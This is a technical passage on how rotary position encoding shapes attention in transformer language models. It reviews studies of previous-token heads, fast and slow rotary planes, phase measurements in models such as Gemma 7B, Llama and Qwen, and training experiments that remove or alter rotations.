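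A single head without any position encoding cannot attend reliably to the previous token (Proposition 5.2 of Barbero and colleagues). In a sequence with a special opening token followed by the same word twice, the two copies of the word have identical keys, so the last query gives them equal weight. The opening token also gets some weight, so each copy gets less than half. The proof applies to a head in isolation, since heads in deeper layers can use order information from the causal mask.

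This construction would produce query and key matrices of rank one. Wendler proposed searching trained models for such matrices but had not yet done so. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds nearly rank-one queries and keys in the slash-dominant heads of several open models.

### Fast and slow planes in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues looked for this construction in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google. Each layer has 16 heads with 256-dimensional queries and keys, so each head has 128 planes. For ten Shakespeare quotations, they measured the average length of the queries and keys in each plane. The product of the two lengths is the amplitude A_l, the most that a plane can add to or subtract from the score.

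In every layer, the slowest planes had the largest lengths on average. Only some heads, mostly in the first and last layers, used the fast planes noticeably. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern. Barbero and colleagues found the same preference for slow planes in Llama 3.1 8B, whose base is 500,000 instead of 10,000.

In Gemma's first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for their use of fast planes. Head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one, regardless of meaning. Barbero and colleagues could not explain what purpose head 5 serves, since a head that copies each token to itself does much the same as the residual stream.

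To test how closely these heads follow the construction, they compared the scores with |q| |k| / √d, the highest value possible for vectors of those lengths. A score equals this limit when the query and key point in the same direction after the rotation. In head 5, the current token's score reached 70–81% of the limit for six of the tokens they list. In head 8, the previous token's score reached only 18–45%.

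They describe the learned solution as strikingly similar to their own. This is reasonable for head 5, but head 8 is only a partial match. Its alignment is well above the few percent expected of random vectors in 256 dimensions, yet most of the vectors' length does not contribute to the peak. The comparison also combines all the planes. Plotting φ_l against θ_l would be more direct, because the construction predicts that the planes with large amplitudes fall on a line with slope −1.

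Head 8's attention is sharp even though the alignment is imperfect. For the seven tokens listed, the previous token's score exceeds the current token's by at least 10.6, so the previous token gets at least 40,000 times as much attention weight.

Another head uses both position and content. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special token at the start of the text. Its scores are about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, about 2 for the start token, and zero or negative for the rest. Barbero and colleagues attribute the attention to the apostrophe to the fast planes, and the attention to the start token to a single slow plane with a frequency of about 0.0002.

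They give approximate vectors in this slow plane, so we can calculate its amplitudes and phases. An ordinary token's query is (−4.1, 11.3). Ordinary keys are (11.2, −3.5), and the opening token's key is (−2.5, 1.3).

| Key | Amplitude | Phase (radians) | Contribution at Δ = 0 | Contribution at Δ = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 141 | 2.22 | −85 | −106 |
| Opening token | 34 | −0.74 | 25 | 21 |

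(These contributions are before the division by √256 = 16.)

Over 8,000 tokens, the plane turns by about a quarter of a circle, but the signs stay the same, so the opening token keeps an advantage over ordinary tokens throughout Gemma's context. Slow planes therefore suit content, because their contribution depends on what the key is and changes little with its position.

Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary plane cannot keep its attention on a chosen token in an arbitrarily long text, because the rotation eventually reverses the sign of the score. Over a context of 128,000 tokens, the slowest plane makes about two full turns with a base of 10,000, but only about 4% of a turn with a base of 500,000. This may explain why a larger base helps with long texts.

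### Removing some of the rotations

If slow planes carry content, their small rotations should be unnecessary. Barbero and colleagues tested this with p-RoPE, which rotates only the fastest fraction p of the planes. They trained models with the Gemma 2B architecture from scratch on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, with 8,192 tokens per sequence. The table gives the perplexity on held-out text.

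| Planes that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| All, base 10,000 | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |

Stopping rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes did no harm, as predicted, but it is less clear whether it helped. The improvement over ordinary RoPE was 0.5% on Wikipedia and almost nothing on FlanV2, and Barbero and colleagues report no repeated runs to show how much such figures vary by chance.

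The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple division of roles between fast and slow planes. Stopping the fastest quarter also gave a slightly lower perplexity than ordinary RoPE on Wikipedia, and only a slightly higher one on FlanV2. If the remaining planes keep their usual frequencies, the fastest of them turns by 0.1 radians per token. With equal amplitudes, the drop from a peak to its neighbours is then nearly 100 times smaller than in ordinary RoPE. Either sharp rotary heads matter little for perplexity, or the model learned another way to attend to the previous token, perhaps using the causal mask. Examining this model's heads would distinguish between these possibilities.

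### Query and key under RoPE

RoPE rotates both the query and the key, and assigning the preferred offset to one or the other is as arbitrary as it is with added embeddings. The score depends on the starting angles only through their difference, φ_l = u_l − v_l, so adding the same angle to both leaves it unchanged. Barbero and colleagues keep the keys fixed and rotate the queries in their illustration, but do the reverse in their proof. Wendler's version rotates the queries.

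RoPE reduces the freedom to rewrite the weights with an invertible matrix A. A must also commute with the rotation R, or the scores would change at some offsets. When all the frequencies differ, A can only rotate each plane by some angle and scale it by some factor, which leaves two free parameters per plane, or d per head instead of d². For a 128-dimensional head, the number falls from 16,384 to 128. The planes are fixed, so amplitudes and phases are well defined, but the angle of the query alone is still arbitrary.

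More can be said when heads share keys. In grouped-query attention, which many models use to save memory, several query heads read the same keys. Let u_l and u′_l be the starting angles of the queries in two such heads. The phases are u_l − v_l and u′_l − v_l, and their difference is

φ_l − φ′_l = u_l − u′_l

When two heads share a key, the key's angle cancels in the comparison between them. If the heads peak at offsets k and k′, then in the fast planes that both use, their queries must differ by about −θ_l (k − k′). For example, the queries of a head that attends two tokens back must start one rotation step behind those of a head that attends one token back. The heads could also prefer different offsets because they weight the planes differently, but this difference also lies in the queries, since the shared key has the same length for both heads. The part of the angle common to both heads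 can still come from either the queries or the key.

Barbero and colleagues plotted the query lengths of four heads that share keys in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One head, which attends to the current token, used fast planes much more than the other three. This difference is consistent with the derivation, but they do not report the phases or the other heads' preferred offsets. A stronger check would take two heads that share keys but have sharp peaks at different offsets, and compare the angles of their mean queries plane by plane.

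*TriAttention* scores each shared key once for every query head in the group, because the heads have different mean queries, and keeps the key if any of the scores is high.

### Variations on RoPE in current models

Open-weight models now vary the standard scheme in several ways, and each affects what an analyst should measure. The simplest change is a larger base. Qwen3 uses 1,000,000, according to *WavePrune* (2026). With a base of 10,000, 16 of the 64 planes in a 128-dimensional head turn faster than 0.1 radians per token. The count falls to 12 with a base of 500,000 and 11 with 1,000,000. Larger bases leave fewer planes for singling out a nearby token.

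Partial rotation does not rotate some coordinates of the queries and keys. Barbero and colleagues cite GPT-NeoX-20B and DeepSeek-V2 as earlier models that benefited from it. In the formula, θ_l is zero for these coordinates, so they add a dot product that does not depend on the offset. The offset curve should therefore include only the rotated planes, and a large total amplitude no longer implies that a head can use position. In the unrotated coordinates, any invertible matrix applied to the queries can still be cancelled by a matching one applied to the keys.

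*AdaRoPE* (2026) notes that setting every frequency to zero is the same as having no position encoding. Some models do this in some of their layers, and Wendler suggests it as a way to make matching content easier, which is difficult under RoPE. Heads in these layers have no phases to measure. If one of them attends to the previous token, it must rely on information that the causal mask or earlier rotary heads have put into the residual stream. The tools for GPT-2's later layers, such as positional kernels and tests with repeated tokens, are therefore suitable for these heads.

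Other models normalise each query and key to a standard length before rotating it, usually with a learned gain for each coordinate. Analysts must then measure amplitudes after normalisation, because the weight matrices alone no longer determine them. Normalisation also limits how sharp a head can be. With gains of 1, each vector has length √d, so the scaled score can't exceed √d, which is 11.3 for 128 dimensions. With a rotary base of 10,000, a previous-token head that spread this length equally over all its planes would give the previous token only 1.4 times as much attention as either of that token's neighbours. If the head put all the length in the fastest plane, the ratio would be about 180. Unless the gains are large, a sharp positional head should therefore concentrate its query and key length in the fastest planes.

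Mean queries and keys still seem usable with multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a smaller shared vector. *TriAttention* tested GLM-4.7-Flash, which uses this design, and found that the ratio of mean length exceeded 0.95 in 97% of heads. The correlation between predicted and actual scores exceeded 0.5 in 52% of heads, almost the same share as in Qwen3-8B.

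## How do trained rotary heads come to prefer one offset?

A rotary head prefers the same offset throughout a text only if the amplitudes and phases of its planes change little from token to token. Gemma 7B's two positional heads suggest that training can produce such stability. Cheng and colleagues looked for such heads in three models, measured their queries and keys before rotation, and tested which planes the heads depend on.

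### Finding the heads

They call a head slash-dominant at offset Δ if its average attention along that diagonal reaches a threshold κ:

(1 / (N − Δ)) Σ S_(i, i−Δ) ≥ κ

Here S_(i, i−Δ) is the attention weight from position i to the token Δ positions back, N is the length of the prompt, and the left-hand side is also averaged over prompts. They searched Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct for slash-dominant heads, using κ = 0.1 and 500 prompts from a collection of long documents, each cut to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four positions, which tend to attract attention regardless of the query. All three models had such heads at offsets below 5.

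A head that attended evenly to every visible token would score only about 0.001 at Δ = 1, so the threshold of 0.1 is far above chance. But a head can meet it without concentrating on a single offset. One that divided its attention equally among the last five tokens would score 0.2 at each of those offsets and count as slash-dominant at all of them.

To test whether the heads depend on meaningful text, Cheng and colleagues ran the models on prompts of 6,000 random tokens. The slash scores were generally as high as before or higher, and most of the heads kept more than half of their original score, so the heads don't depend on grammar or meaning. For Δ = 0, however, content could still matter, because every token matches itself even in random text, and a head could attend to identical tokens, as GPT-2 small's duplicate-token heads do. Examining the queries and keys is more informative.

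### Why near-constant queries and keys leave the pattern to RoPE

Stack a head's queries for one prompt, before rotation, as the rows of a matrix with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on. The measure

r_1 = σ_1² / Σ σ_l²

equals 1 if all the queries lie along a single direction, in which case the matrix has rank one. In each model, the average r_1 over the slash-dominant heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, and it was lower over all heads. A value of 0.9 still allows a typical vector to lie about 18 degrees from the common direction. The lengths of the queries and keys also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12% of the mean.

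The consequences follow in a few steps:

1. If every query equals q and every key equals k, each plane has one amplitude A_l and one phase φ_l for all pairs of tokens.
2. The score is then a single function of the offset, f(Δ) = Σ A_l cos(θ_l Δ + φ_l), and is constant along every diagonal.
3. If f has a clear maximum at Δ = k, the softmax gives most of each query's attention to the token k back.
4. Replacing the tokens changes neither q nor k, so the diagonal survives on random text.

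When content is held constant, only the rotation can make one key score higher than another. All the heads in a model share the same frequencies, but different heads in Qwen2.5 peak at offsets of 0, 1 and 2. That difference must come from the amplitudes and phases, which the model learns, so Cheng and colleagues go too far when they say that the frequencies entirely determine where the peak lies.

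The evidence also indicates that at least one of the two matrices is nearly rank one, but not always both. If only the keys are constant, each query's scores still depend on offset alone, but different queries could peak at different offsets. If only the queries are constant, each key has its own curve of score against offset, and the key's content can raise or lower the score at the preferred offset. In either case, the head cannot match identical tokens, which largely answers the objection about Δ = 0.

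Near-constant vectors don't guarantee a sharp diagonal, because f can be nearly flat. They may also be common outside slash-dominant heads, since *TriAttention* found similarly constant queries in most heads of Qwen3-8B.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, propose a weaker condition, that consecutive queries resemble each other and consecutive keys do too. The score for positions i + 1 and j + 1 is then close to the score for i and j, so high attention continues along a diagonal even if the vectors drift slowly over the text. They present this as an explanation that doesn't rely exclusively on fast planes. It explains why a diagonal persists, but not which diagonal the head prefers or how narrow it is, so fast planes could still have a special role.

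The residual vectors and the weight matrices both have much higher rank than the resulting queries and keys, so neither alone explains the constancy of the queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues examined the first layer, where the input is just the token embeddings. In Gemma and Llama, these embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so they all make a similar angle with one axis. The query and key matrices of slash-dominant heads amplify that axis relative to the rest. The component along the axis resembles the constant coordinate that Wendler assumed when building a previous-token head by hand. The projections onto the axis varied very little in Gemma and somewhat more in Llama.

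For Qwen2.5, Cheng and colleagues attribute the constancy to large biases added to the queries and keys. This is inconsistent with their description of the hidden states as much larger, on average, than the biases. A large bias would have this effect, but the explanation needs a clearer measurement.

### Fast planes for the peak, slow planes for the background

Cheng and colleagues then divided the 64 planes of a 128-dimensional head into 21 fast, 21 middle and 22 slow ones. They froze six planes of one band by leaving them unrotated, recalculated the attention weights and compared the slash scores. Freezing fast planes lowered the scores in all three models, freezing middle planes lowered them mildly, and freezing slow planes had the least effect. The experiment intervened on the head's attention pattern but did not test the model's predictions.

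Freezing the slow planes can hardly move a peak at Δ = 1, because with Llama 3's base of 500,000, even the fastest of them makes less than a fifth of a turn in 6,000 tokens. Planes in the middle band turn by at most about 0.013 radians per token, which is too little to separate neighbouring tokens but enough to lower the score hundreds of tokens away. The mild effect of freezing them is consistent with their suppressing repeats of the peak.

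Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, averaged the queries and keys in each plane of Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The largest averages were mostly in planes that rotate too slowly to complete one turn within the model's context. Jonasson calls a plane a rotary offset feature if its contribution to the score is higher at Δ = 0 than at any later offset in the context.

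Two limits follow from this definition. Let n be the context length and let ψ_l = −φ_l be the angle by which the key starts ahead of the query, measured from 0 to 2π. The plane contributes A_l cos(θ_l Δ − ψ_l). A full turn would return this to its starting value, so

θ_l < 2π / n

The contribution must also fall at first, which requires ψ_l > π. It reaches its minimum when the plane has turned by ψ_l − π and regains its starting value after twice that angle. To prevent this within the context,

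ψ_l > π + nθ_l / 2

In Phi-1, for example, the context is 2,048 tokens and the plane with the largest outliers turns by about 0.001 radians per token, so the second limit is 4.17 radians. At that angle, the plane's contribution is negative throughout the context. It falls from −0.52A at Δ = 0 to −A at Δ = 1,024, then rises back to −0.52A at Δ = 2,048.

Jonasson checked how many of the large average keys (those with a length above 6 in their plane) met each limit:

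| Model | Planes slow enough | Large keys | Met frequency limit | Met angle limit | Met angle limit within 0.1 radians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% | 84% |

Together the two limits allow only about a tenth of the combinations of plane and angle, so these figures are far above chance. The frequency limit held better than the angle limit. DeepSeek's heads share rotary keys, and Jonasson counted each key 16 times, so the 640 DeepSeek entries represent only 40 separate cases. The figures don't show how many planes within the limits have small keys, so we can't use the limits to predict that a particular plane will have large ones.

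In one Phi-1 head that favours the last few tokens, Jonasson removed the slow plane from the averaged curve. At distances up to 50 tokens, this raised all the scores about equally, and the softmax cancels a uniform increase. At longer distances, the faster planes' contribution sometimes returned close to its starting level, so without the slow plane the head would have attended to those distant tokens. The calculation uses average vectors and does not run the altered model, so it illustrates what the slow plane does but does not prove it.

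Cheng and colleagues therefore measure something different from Jonasson. A plane's contribution can change by at most about A_l θ_l from one token to the next. A plane with θ = 0.001 would need 1,000 times the amplitude of a plane with θ = 1 to separate neighbours equally well. Such a plane can have the largest amplitude in a head and still contribute almost nothing to the choice between Δ = 1 and Δ = 2.

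Jonasson also found that in Phi-1's fastest plane, the heads with the largest keys had ψ close to 1 radian. That plane turns by 1 radian per token, so this is the phase a previous-token head needs. The evidence is descriptive and comes from a single plane, but it compares the phase with the frequency directly, unlike the published measurements of Gemma's heads.

Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, measured the effect of a plane's rotation separately from the rest of its contribution. They removed one plane from a head's scores and measured how much the head's attention distribution changed. They then restored the plane without its rotation and measured the change again. In several Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1, heads that retrieve information by content depended on the slowest planes, but mostly not on their rotation. Heads with stronger positional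 dependence relied on the rotation of faster planes, and many heads did both.

A narrow band of planes separated the two groups, and its rotation also mattered. To find what determines the band's position, Shi and colleagues trained three models of 380 million parameters. With training sequences of 2,048 tokens, the band had periods of 2,650 to 3,533 tokens at a base of 10,000 and 2,650 to 4,080 tokens at a base of 1,000,000. With sequences of 4,096 tokens, it had a period of about 6,283 tokens. In the first two models, the band started at the fastest plane that doesn't complete a turn within a training sequence, which is Jonasson's frequency limit. Changing the base moved the band to different planes but kept its period about the same, so the training length seems to determine its position.

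### Direction and the imaginary part

According to *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026), the imaginary part of each plane's query-key product lets a rotary head distinguish one token back from one token ahead. This Li is not the Li who wrote *Position Encoding in Transformers*.

Write the query's two coordinates in a plane as the complex number |q_l| e^(iu_l) and the key's as |k_l| e^(iv_l), where i is the imaginary unit. The query times the conjugate of the key is

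A_l e^(iφ_l) = A_l cos φ_l + i A_l sin φ_l

After rotation, the plane's contribution to the score is A_l cos φ_l cos(θ_l Δ) − A_l sin φ_l sin(θ_l Δ). Only the sine term differs between Δ and −Δ, so

score(Δ) − score(−Δ) = −2 Σ A_l sin φ_l sin(θ_l Δ)

For a previous-token head with φ_l = −θ_l, this equals 2 Σ A_l sin²θ_l at Δ = 1, which is positive. The imaginary part lets the head distinguish back from forward, as the antisymmetric part of M does in models with added embeddings. Under RoPE, the head can do this even when M is symmetric.

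Li set the imaginary parts to zero in each head of Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, one head at a time, and measured the loss on repeated sequences, which the models normally predict by induction. In both Pythia models, the head whose alteration increased the loss most was also the strongest previous-token head. Altering it raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m and from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B. In Llama, altering the second-strongest previous-token head had the largest effect, raising the loss from 0.30 to 0.91. Li suggests that Llama's strongest previous-token head, which is in the first layer, comes too early to supply the induction heads.

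Between 92% and 99% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. These included most of the other previous-token heads, perhaps because several of them do the same thing. The results are strong evidence that a few heads depend on their phases and that the model depends on those heads, but they don't show that every previous-token head is important.

Li also compared seven models by computing Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ| from the eigenvalues λ of each head's M. This measure is zero if M has only real eigenvalues and increases as M becomes more rotational. The table shows where the five strongest previous-token heads rank on this measure among all the heads of their model.

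| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Added embeddings | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Added embeddings | 23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Added embeddings | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on 25% of coordinates | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all coordinates | 79 |

The three RoPE models separate perfectly from the other four, but this would happen by chance 1 time in 35, and two of the three belong to one family. GPT-2's head 4.11 is among the least rotational heads in its model, which fits Yedidia's evidence that the head relies on information from earlier heads.

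The strongest previous-token heads reach high percentiles under RoPE because they retain a property that other heads lose, not because training made M more rotational. Random weight matrices give a value of about 0.61, and these heads stay near it, while the typical head in a RoPE model falls to between 0.40 and 0.45.

To connect the eigenvalue measure with RoPE's phases, Li added summaries of the phases to a statistical model that predicts how strongly each head attends to the previous token. With the standard method, adding them reduced the association between the measure and previous-token attention by 61% in Pythia-410m, 38% in Pythia-1.4B and about 98% in Llama. As a control, Li scrambled which coordinates form a plane and which frequency each plane has, without changing M. The scrambled summaries still removed 31–38% of the association on average. The correct pairing was better than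 scrambled pairings in Pythia-410m (p = 0.039), but not clearly better in Pythia-1.4B (p = 0.12).

Much of this correlation therefore depends on whether a head's weights lie in the rotated coordinates at all, not on the exact planes. The control doesn't weaken the experiment that set the imaginary parts to zero, because that experiment changed the phases and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

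### Diagonals hundreds of tokens back

Cheng and colleagues also found diagonals at long offsets, but they had to lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001. At that level, almost every head would count as slash-dominant at offsets below 10, because most heads attend more to nearby tokens, so they searched only offsets from 500 to 5,000. They tested only Llama and Qwen, since Gemma's context was too short for this setting. In Qwen2.5, for example, they found heads with diagonals at offsets of 804, 937 and 1,934.

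These heads resembled the short-range ones. They kept their diagonals on random tokens, at least one of the query and key matrices had an average r_1 above 0.88, and freezing fast planes again lowered the slash score most. But "slash-dominant" overstates the pattern in a head that gives 0.001 of its attention to an offset, since uniform attention over 6,000 tokens would already give between 0.0002 and 0.00045 at these distances.

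*WavePrune* interprets many distant diagonals as unwanted repeats, which it calls ghosts. It proves that if all queries are equal and all keys are equal, then for any tolerance, infinitely many offsets score within that tolerance of the maximum, because a finite set of rotating planes repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to any earlier arrangement. The theorem doesn't limit how long the first close return takes, and that return may lie far beyond the context if many planes have similar amplitudes. Repeats come sooner when one plane dominates. Yang and colleagues calculated that the diagonals are then one period of that plane apart, and checked this by changing the dominant plane and the rotary base.

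*WavePrune* tests the interpretation by setting each plane's contribution to zero beyond its first full turn. At an offset of 937, only planes slower than 0.0067 radians per token still contribute, which are much too slow to single out one token. This change removed the attention that a previous-token head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B had leaked onto many distant diagonals. Without further training, the average score on a long-context benchmark rose in four of five models, from 35.7 to 40.0 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.5 to 1.2 points in the other three. It fell from 38.2 to 35.2 in the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B.

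This makes it unlikely that sharp long-range diagonals are generally useful. It doesn't settle the question for the heads Cheng and colleagues found, because the two papers tested different models and the cut-off also removes whatever content those planes carry. The Llama 3.1 result shows that some models rely on something beyond the first turn.

### How training reaches the right phases

Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head, in a much simpler setting. A two-layer attention model receives pairs of inputs and labels, x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on, then a new input whose label it must predict. Each label is a linear function of its input, and the function changes from prompt to prompt. The first layer has to pass each x to the y after it, so that the second layer can find the y whose input matches the new one.

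The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Every token embedding contains the same constant vector, in coordinates separate from those that hold x and y. This is an idealised version of the cone.
- The planes that act on x and y barely rotate. Those that act on the constant vector have frequencies whose cosines add up to a pulse, which means that Σ cos(θ_l Δ) is high at Δ = 0 and almost constant at all other offsets within the prompt.
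- Only the query matrices learn, first in one layer and then in the other, and the first layer's queries and keys can use only the constant vector.

Under these assumptions, the first-layer head's attention to the previous token approaches 1, the second layer learns to match inputs, and the prediction error becomes small. Cheng and colleagues argue that the same proof would give an offset of k if each label came k places after its input. The theorem thus explains how the task can determine the phases, but not why a large language model would develop constant queries and keys, since those come from the first and third assumptions.

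The theorem's assumption of a pulse is also hard to satisfy. With d_c coordinates, the matrix of sums Σ cos(θ_l (i − j)) over N positions has rank at most d_c. But the theorem allows errors only of order 1/N away from the pulse, and a matrix that close to a constant plus a pulse must have rank nearly N. So d_c must be at least about N, but the theorem also assumes that N is much larger than the whole embedding dimension. These requirements appear incompatible for long prompts. With 128 coordinates, equal amplitudes and 6,000 positions, the typical ripple away from the pulse is at least 9% of the pulse's height. Cheng and colleagues plotted the sums for the planes that real heads use most and found a similar pulse, so the assumption is a reasonable approximation but not exact.

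Li examined 22 saved training checkpoints each of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. In both models, the head that would become the main previous-token head scored 0.37 for that behaviour at step 512 and 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, the imaginary share of its query-key products rose from among the lowest in the model to the top tenth. The phases and the behaviour appeared together, at least at this checkpoint spacing. Before that, Li could not reliably identify the future previous-token head from its weights. The eigenvalue measure declined among other heads later, over the next hundredfold increase in training data.

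### Which rotations does a model need?

Removing a rotation after training damages the model, which shows that the trained model depends on it, but a model trained without it might have learned another solution. Li tested this with small two-layer models on a task that requires induction. A penalty during training drove the imaginary parts of the products almost to zero. The models still developed a previous-token head and reached full performance, though they took about 1.4 times as long. Their scores used only cosines, which are symmetric, so the causal mask had to block a second peak one token ahead. Li had predicted that suppressing the phases would do more harm. This result comes from five runs per condition on a toy task, and the alternative might be harder for a large language model to learn.

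Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their 380-million-parameter models. When they stopped rotating the two planes in the band after training, average accuracy on retrieval tasks fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while accuracy on commonsense questions barely changed. Stopping other neighbouring pairs did no comparable damage on the retrieval tasks with the longest prompts. They then trained new models without some of the rotations. In the table, plane 0 is the fastest, and the last two columns show how often the model found a planted piece of information in one test.

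| Planes that rotate | Commonsense | Retrieval | Planted item, 2K tokens | Planted item, 4K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 42.7% | 27.7% | 47.4% | 11.0% |
| 0–22 (band included) | 42.5% | 30.8% | 89.8% | 11.8% |
| 0–20 (band excluded) | 42.6% | 30.2% | 100.0% | 83.2% |

A model trained with the band depends on it, but a model trained without it does just as well at the training length of 2,048 tokens and much better at 4,096. The model without the band still failed at some lengths in between. The experiment kept the fast planes, so it doesn't test whether previous-token heads need them.

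*WavePrune*'s training experiments restrict the fast planes more severely, allowing a plane with θ = 1 to contribute only within about six tokens. GPT-2-sized models trained this way had about the same loss as ordinary RoPE models at the training length and a lower loss at twice that length. On a synthetic sequence in which each number depended on the previous four, doubling the length left 82.8% of the attention on nearby tokens intact, compared with 76.7% for ordinary RoPE. Short-range heads apparently need only the first turn of a fast plane.

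*AdaRoPE* lets each head learn its own frequencies and a factor that scales its scores. In a model with 430 million parameters, the training loss was 2.692 with standard RoPE, 2.685 when all heads shared one learned set of frequencies, and 2.663 when each head had its own. Heads therefore seem to benefit from different frequencies, though the differences in loss are small. ALiBi, which uses no rotations, reached 2.671 in the same comparison and roughly matched RoPE in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Models with no position encoding consistently had losses 0.04 to 0.07 higher than those with RoPE.

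A simpler task shows why the best frequencies differ. *AdaRoPE* trained a one-layer, one-head model to report whether a marked token lay within a certain window of distances. With fixed frequencies, the head relied on only a few planes, and it used slower ones for wider windows.

The phases and frequencies also have to stay matched. If a previous-token head has φ_l = −θ_l in every plane, dividing all the frequencies by four to extend the context, without changing the phases, moves the peak from one token back to four. *AdaRoPE* warns of this drift when a method slows all the planes alike. When it learned new frequencies for Llama-3-8B while keeping the model's weights fixed, the changes were largely confined to the slow planes, which suggests that the fast planes were already well suited to short-range attention. After training on only 100 long texts, the average score on a long-context benchmark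 at 64,000 tokens was 51.9, compared with 12.8 for YaRN, a standard method that adjusts the frequencies identically in every head. Part of this gain comes from the learned scaling of the attention scores.
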